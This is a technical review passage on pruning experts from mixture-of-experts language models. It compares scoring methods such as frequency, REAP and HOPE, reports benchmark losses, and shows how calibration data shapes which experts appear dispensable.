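A pruned model usually still runs $k$ experts per token. If one of a token's experts has been removed, the router picks the remaining expert with the next-highest score and recomputes the weights. In the first section's example, four experts had scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and the top two ran.

| Expert removed | Experts that run | Weights |
|---|---|---|
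| None | 1 and 2 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Expert 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| Expert 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.71 and 0.29 |

Let $P$ be the set of removed experts, $R(x)$ the replacements for a token, and $g'_i$ the new weights. The layer's output then changes by

$$y - y' = \Big[\sum_{j \in P \cap T(x)} g_j F_j(x) - \sum_{i \in R(x)} g'_i F_i(x)\Big] + \sum_{i \in T(x) \setminus P} (g_i - g'_i)\,F_i(x)$$

The bracket is the effect of swapping experts, and the last sum is the effect of rescaling the remaining experts. Tseng and colleagues try to reduce only the swapping effect, arguing that rescaling usually matters little. That is reasonable for experts near the cut-off. In the example, losing expert 2 raises expert 1's weight by only 0.14, but losing expert 1 raises expert 2's weight by 0.44.

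The swap does no harm if the replacement produces the same output as the missing expert. Engmann and colleagues set an expert's output to zero without replacing it, so the increases in loss they measured could differ from those in a pruned model.

### Scores for choosing experts

Most methods run calibration data through the model, score every expert, and remove the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. Let $X_i$ be the set of calibration tokens that go to expert $i$, and $n_i$ the number of tokens in that set.

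- **Frequency** is simply $n_i$.
- **Expert activation norm** is $\sum_{x \in X_i} \lVert F_i(x) \rVert$, the summed length of the expert's outputs. A variant uses the mean instead of the sum.
- **REAP** is $\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i \lVert F_i(x) \rVert$, the mean length of the output after multiplication by the routing weight.

Suppose one of two experts must be removed. Over 10,000 tokens, the router chooses expert A 50 times, with a mean weighted output of 2.0, and expert B 500 times, with a mean of 0.1.

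| Score | Expert A | Expert B | Expert removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 50 | 500 | A |
| REAP | 2.0 | 0.1 | B |
| Summed weighted output | 100 | 50 | B |

A's total contribution is twice B's, although the router chooses A a tenth as often. Ranking experts by frequency would wrongly remove A because it doesn't account for the size of their outputs. REAP accounts for size but not for the number of tokens each expert receives. If the router chose A only 20 times, A's total would be 40, less than B's 50, but REAP would still remove B.

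*FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2027) scores each expert by its selection frequency times its mean effect when selected. To calculate this, Li and Xu subtract the expert's contribution for each token and measure the squared change in the vector that the next part of the network reads. They then average these squared changes over all calibration tokens, counting zero where the expert didn't run.

Their score also accounts for normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters the next block. Suppose a layer's final vector is $(10, 0)$. If an expert contributed $(1, 0)$, removing it leaves $(9, 0)$, which is almost identical to the original after normalisation. If the expert contributed $(0, 1)$, removing it leaves $(10, -1)$, which points in a different direction. Both contributions have the same length, so a score based only on length would rate them equally.

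### Experts that work in pairs

All of these scores rate experts one at a time. HOPE, the method that Tseng and colleagues introduced in September 2026, also considers which experts run together. It builds a matrix for each layer from the tokens on which experts $i$ and $j$ both run, of which there are $n_{ij}$:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}} \sum_{x:\, i,j \in T(x)} g_i g_j\,\lVert F_i(x) \rVert\,\lVert F_j(x) \rVert$$

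It then looks for the set $P$ of the required size with the smallest total $\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in P} M_{ij}$. Ranking experts by the diagonal entries gives almost the same order as REAP (rank correlation 0.988), so any difference between the methods comes from the off-diagonal entries, which describe pairs of experts.

For example, suppose experts 1 and 2 always run on the same 100 tokens, expert 3 runs on 100 others, and each expert's weighted output has length 1. REAP rates all three equally. But removing experts 1 and 2 takes away a combined length of up to 2 on each of 100 tokens, so the squared lengths sum to as much as 400. Removing experts 1 and 3 takes away a length of 1 on each of 200 tokens, so the squared lengths sum to 200. HOPE would therefore remove expert 3 and one of the other two.

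Tseng and colleagues prove that a total of this kind limits the squared error from swapping experts. The limit is loose because it includes the factor $(1+\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the longest to the shortest expert output in the layer, so a ratio of 5 gives a factor of 36. The proof also divides every entry by the total number of tokens, while in practice the method divides by $n_{ij}$ to avoid undervaluing rare pairs. Because the matrix uses only lengths, HOPE can't distinguish two experts that do the same thing from two that complement each other.

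### How much do the pruned models lose?

Tseng and colleagues removed 10 to 50% of the experts in each layer of GLM-4.5-Air and two Qwen3.5 models, without retraining. The models had up to 122 billion parameters. One calibration set contained coding exercises, and the other contained records of AI agents fixing software. They tested the models on eight standard benchmarks at six removal rates and on the agent benchmark SWE-Bench Pro at three. Across the three models and two calibration sets, this makes 54 conditions.

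Frequency ranked last in 43 of the 54, REAP in five, and HOPE in one. HOPE's average rank among the five methods was 2.07 overall and 1.58 at 50% removal, where REAP's was 2.42.

The next table gives absolute scores for GLM-4.5-Air, calibrated on the coding exercises, because ranks don't show how much a model lost. PopQA tests recall of facts and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Benchmark | Method | Unpruned | 10% removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
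|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | HOPE | 30.2 | 20.6 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| | REAP | 30.2 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| | Frequency | 30.2 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | HOPE | 58.7 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 35.1 |
| | REAP | 58.7 | 57.3 | 55.7 | 23.8 |
| | Frequency | 58.7 | 51.0 | 30.1 | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | HOPE | 28.7 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| | REAP | 28.7 | 33.2 | 34.1 | 26.9 |
| | Frequency | 28.7 | 27.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

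The frequency rows for LiveCodeBench are the clearest evidence that rarely used experts can still be useful. The calibration data was code, so the removed experts were the ones GLM used least on code. Removing the least used quarter nearly halved its programming score, and removing the least used half left it able to solve almost nothing.

Recall fell much sooner than coding under HOPE and REAP. Removing a tenth of the experts cut GLM's PopQA score by 29 to 46%, depending on the method, but raised its agent score under both HOPE and REAP. Tseng and colleagues suggest that pruning can remove experts that only add noise to the tested task. Pruning by frequency preserved the most recall at every removal rate, perhaps because often-used experts tend to be generalists, but the experiments don't test this.

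The agent results are the strongest evidence for removal. After HOPE used the agent records to choose half the experts for removal, the SWE-Bench Pro scores were 50.6 for the largest model (50.2 unpruned), 40.8 for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model (41.8 unpruned) and 28.9 for GLM (28.7 unpruned). Pruning by frequency wasn't always the worst method. With the coding exercises as calibration data, the largest model scored 45.7 when pruned by frequency, 43.8 with HOPE and 39.6 with REAP.

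Coding ability can drop suddenly as pruning increases. The smaller Qwen model scored 64.3 on LiveCodeBench before pruning. It scored 62.4 after HOPE removed 40% of its experts using the coding exercises, and 48.0 after HOPE removed 50%. With REAP, the score at 40% removal was 41.9.

Averages over benchmarks can hide such losses. When HOPE removed half of the largest model's experts, the model's average on the eight standard benchmarks rose from 39.3 to 43.8, although its LiveCodeBench score fell from 42.6 to 27.0. Much of the rise came from MMLU, which went from 26.7 to 48.9. A score of 26.7 is close to guessing on four-option questions, yet the unpruned model solved 94% of GSM8K's mathematics problems. The low score therefore probably reflects how it formatted its answers rather than what it knew. Both unpruned Qwen models also scored only 0.35 on PopQA, so of the three models, that benchmark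 could reveal a loss of recall only in GLM.

### Busy duplicates and rare specialists

Suppose a layer has three experts and runs one per token. Experts 1 and 2 are identical and each handle 40% of the tokens, while expert 3 does something different for the remaining 20%. Removing the least used expert means removing expert 3, and the layer loses what only that expert does. Removing expert 2 instead loses nothing, provided that the router sends its tokens to expert 1. A heavily used expert can therefore be safer to remove than a rarely used one.

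The condition about the router matters because two experts can produce the same output and still have different router scores. If expert 3 is the second choice for expert 2's tokens, removing expert 2 sends those tokens to expert 3, even when a different expert produces the same output as expert 2.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, an October study, designed a method around this kind of overlap. Let $\mu_i$ be the average output of expert $i$, and let $\Pi_S$ keep only the part of a vector that the average outputs of the retained experts can reproduce in combination. The method looks for a set $S$ that makes

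$$\sum_i w_i\,\lVert \mu_i - \Pi_S\,\mu_i \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, adding one expert at a time. The weight $w_i$ is the expert's usage frequency. In the three-expert example, with outputs of length 1 at right angles, keeping experts 1 and 2 gives an error of 0.2, and keeping 1 and 3 gives zero.

Frequency therefore has a different use here. It determines how much weight the formula gives to reproducing an expert's output, while the rest of the formula measures whether other experts can already reproduce it. When the researchers removed half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding the frequency weights raised the average score over all tasks from 46.1 to 57.1. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the weights made almost no difference (29.8 without, 30.5 with).

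As the only criterion, frequency did badly in this study too. The table shows the average score on four general benchmarks for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Method, with half the experts removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unpruned model, for comparison | 77.3 |
| Overlap method with frequency weights | 56.7 |
| REAP | 55.9 |
| Random removal | 48.2 |
| Frequency | 29.4 |

Choosing experts by how often they were used was much worse than choosing at random. This agrees with the results of Tseng and colleagues, who tested frequency only on its own.

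*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* supports the same point with a theorem and an experiment. It proves that there are layers in which keeping the highest-scoring experts causes a fixed error, because several of them are near-duplicates, while keeping a more varied set of the same size causes none. An expert's score is its average routing probability when selected, multiplied by the typical size of its output.

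In the experiment, the researchers kept eight of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, or in some versions averaged a larger selection into eight. They joined these into an ordinary dense layer and briefly trained the result to imitate the original model. Versions built from the most frequently used experts averaged about 37% on five benchmarks. Versions built from experts that the router chose rarely, but with high probability when it did, averaged 40 to 41%, and adding a penalty for similarity raised this to 42 to 43%. But these dense models run every retained part on every token, so the ranking might differ in a model that still has a router.

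### When does frequency do better?

Two other studies report good results for frequency or something equivalent to it. Li and Xu removed half of OLMoE's experts, calibrating and testing on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose from 15.4 to 32.5 with their own score, to 49.1 with frequency, and to 3,596 with REAP. REAP can keep an expert with large outputs on a handful of tokens over one with moderate outputs on thousands, which greatly worsens a measure that averages over every token. When a model writes a program, one bad token can spoil the result, which may partly explain why frequency did so badly on code in the experiments of Tseng and colleagues.

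*It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) treats routing as a random walk. Each step leads from an expert that a token used in one layer to an expert that it used in the next, and the last layer leads back to the first. The method removes the experts that this walk visits least in the long run. The visit rate works out to be the expert's ordinary share of usage, although the paper presents it as a measure of dependencies between layers. Each time the router selects an expert, it adds $k$ steps into that expert and $k$ steps out of it, apart from small effects at the ends of a text. When the steps into and out of every expert balance in this way, a random walk visits each expert in proportion to how often the router selected it.

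MAESTRO therefore, in effect, removes experts by frequency of use, which it counts while the model generates text from 250 samples of general instruction data. With every method they compared, Goel and colleagues removed half the experts and then briefly fine-tuned the attention layers. On average, GPT-OSS-20B kept 92.6% of its original performance with MAESTRO, 89.4% with REAP and 83.9% with random removal. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 93.4%, 90.3% and 78.8%.

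Frequency may have done better here because the calibration data was broader, because the model generated the text itself, or because fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. The percentages look high partly because many of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model that only guessed would still keep much of the original score.

### The calibration data decides which experts look useless

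The agent records that Tseng and colleagues used as calibration data contain little school mathematics. When they removed the quarter of experts used least often on these records from the smaller Qwen model, its GSM8K score fell from 92% to 15%. When they removed the same share by frequency of use on the coding exercises, the score stayed at 92%. With HOPE, the score was 94% with either dataset, which suggests that the experts lost in the first case had large outputs on the few tokens routed to them.

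Removing experts that are rarely used on one task can hurt performance even on a closely related task. Wang, Tao and colleagues removed the half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts that were used least often on 32 GSM8K training problems. The pruned model scored 87.8 on GSM8K, slightly above the unpruned model's 86.4, but its score on MATH500, a set of harder problems, fell from 90.0 to 27.4.

Which experts HOPE and REAP remove also depends on the calibration data. With different random samples from one calibration set, the sets of removed experts had an average overlap above 0.95 (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either). Between the coding and agent data, the overlap was 0.60 for HOPE and 0.61 for REAP, so about a quarter of the experts removed with one dataset were not removed with the other.

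Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) measured in *KEEP* how well a choice of experts transfers between subjects. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they selected the half of the experts with the highest REAP scores on prompts from one subject. The table shows these experts' share of the total score on each subject.

| Experts selected on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
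| Mathematics | 93% | 82% | 71% | 53% |
| Code | 88% | 92% | 69% | 56% |
| Science | 82% | 75% | 92% | 57% |
| Creative writing | 54% | 59% | 63% | 98% |

A random half of the experts would account for about 50% of the contribution on average, so the experts selected on mathematics were hardly better than random for creative writing. The table covers only three prompts per subject, and it measures contribution rather than accuracy.

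Calibrating on prompts alone can also mislead. Only 57 to 59% of the experts in the top quarter while the models processed a prompt were also in the top quarter while they generated the answer.

For this reason, KEEP blocks experts only temporarily. It runs the prompt through the full model, uses the routing to predict which experts the answer will need, and blocks the others until the answer is finished. Across three models, accuracy was at least 99% of the full model's with half the experts available, and 90 to 97% with a quarter. Most experts are therefore dispensable for any one request, but this doesn't show that they can be removed from the model permanently.

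Studies that calibrate on general text can still report very different scores. Wang, Tao and colleagues used REAP to remove half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts and report an MMLU score of 58.8 after calibration on web text, while Li and Xu report 23.1 for the same method, model and share of experts removed after calibration on Wikipedia. Differences in how the researchers implemented the method or ran the test may also have contributed to the gap.

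### Inactive neurons inside selected experts

A selected expert may need only a small share of its neurons for a given token. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-Expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, tested this in six models. For each token, they set the least active neurons in the selected experts to zero and measured what share they could remove this way before the average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks fell below 95% of its original level. The limit was 26.5% in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and 89.3% in the largest, with 397 billion.

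One expert in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 512 neurons. With 95% of activity switched off, 284 of them never ran on a sample of Wikipedia text, while fewer than ten ran more than 2,000 times each. The neurons that "never ran" were never active enough to survive the cut, and other text might have activated them.

Accuracy fell sooner on longer answers. On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 84.5% with 30% of the routed neurons off and to 76.0% with 60% off. It stayed at about that level until 95% were off, then dropped to 1.2% when all of them were. The most affected 5% of tokens accounted for 55% of the total change in the model's predictions. When Park and colleagues trained a small network to decide how many neurons to use for each token, accuracy returned to 89.8% with an average of 93% of the neurons off.

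These neurons were unnecessary for particular tokens, and all of them stayed in memory. *TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) removed neurons permanently instead. Its method keeps the most important experts whole and shrinks the rest, so the router can still choose any expert. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, code and science questions. EASY-EP removes whole experts.

| Model and share of expert parameters kept | Unpruned | Whole experts, by frequency | Whole experts, EASY-EP | Neurons, from every expert | Neurons, TENP |
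|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 60% | 53.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 30% | 53.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 24.2 | 39.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 60% | 61.2 | 39.8 | 48.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 30% | 61.2 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

Shrinking the less important experts did much less damage than deleting whole experts to save the same amount of memory. An expert with a low score can therefore contain neurons worth keeping, just as a small share of neurons proved essential to coding in the neuron-level study described earlier. He, Zhu and Xiong chose the neurons using 128 examples from each domain they tested, so the table doesn't show the damage in other domains.

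### Wasted from the start, or useful during training?

If a finished model can do without an expert, the expert's parameters may have been wasted from the start, or the expert may have helped the model learn and become unnecessary later. Pruning a finished model can't tell us which explanation is right, because it only tests whether the model needs the expert after training.

The teacher–student theorem of Liao and Kyrillidis gives a theoretical reason to take the second one seriously. In their setting, surplus experts can be removed safely at the end, but starting with more experts makes it more likely that some expert will match each part of the task.

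The closest experimental evidence comes from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*. After training on about 4 billion tokens, the dense model built from eight selected experts per layer averaged 58.1%, while a model of the same size with random feed-forward layers and the original attention averaged 45.4%. The retained experts had clearly learned something that was slow to relearn, but this comparison does not test whether the other 120 experts per layer had helped them learn it.

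A more decisive experiment would return to earlier points in training.

1. Train a model, save versions along the way, and find a group of experts whose removal at the end causes no measurable loss.
2. Remove the same experts from the saved versions, including the untrained one, and continue training each on the same data in the same order.
3. Compare the final models with the original, and with models that lost the same number of randomly chosen experts at the same points.

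If the group was wasted, removing it at any point should make no difference. If it was useful during training, removing it early should raise the final loss, but removing it late should not. The random removals are needed because removing any experts sends more tokens to each of the rest, which could itself help or harm the model. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment from several starting points, since a small early change can alter which expert takes on which role.

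Showing that removing experts causes "no measurable loss" is hard, because the result depends on what researchers measure. After HOPE removed a quarter of GLM's experts, the model's factual recall score fell by more than two-thirds, but researchers who tested only code would have concluded that the removed experts were nearly useless.
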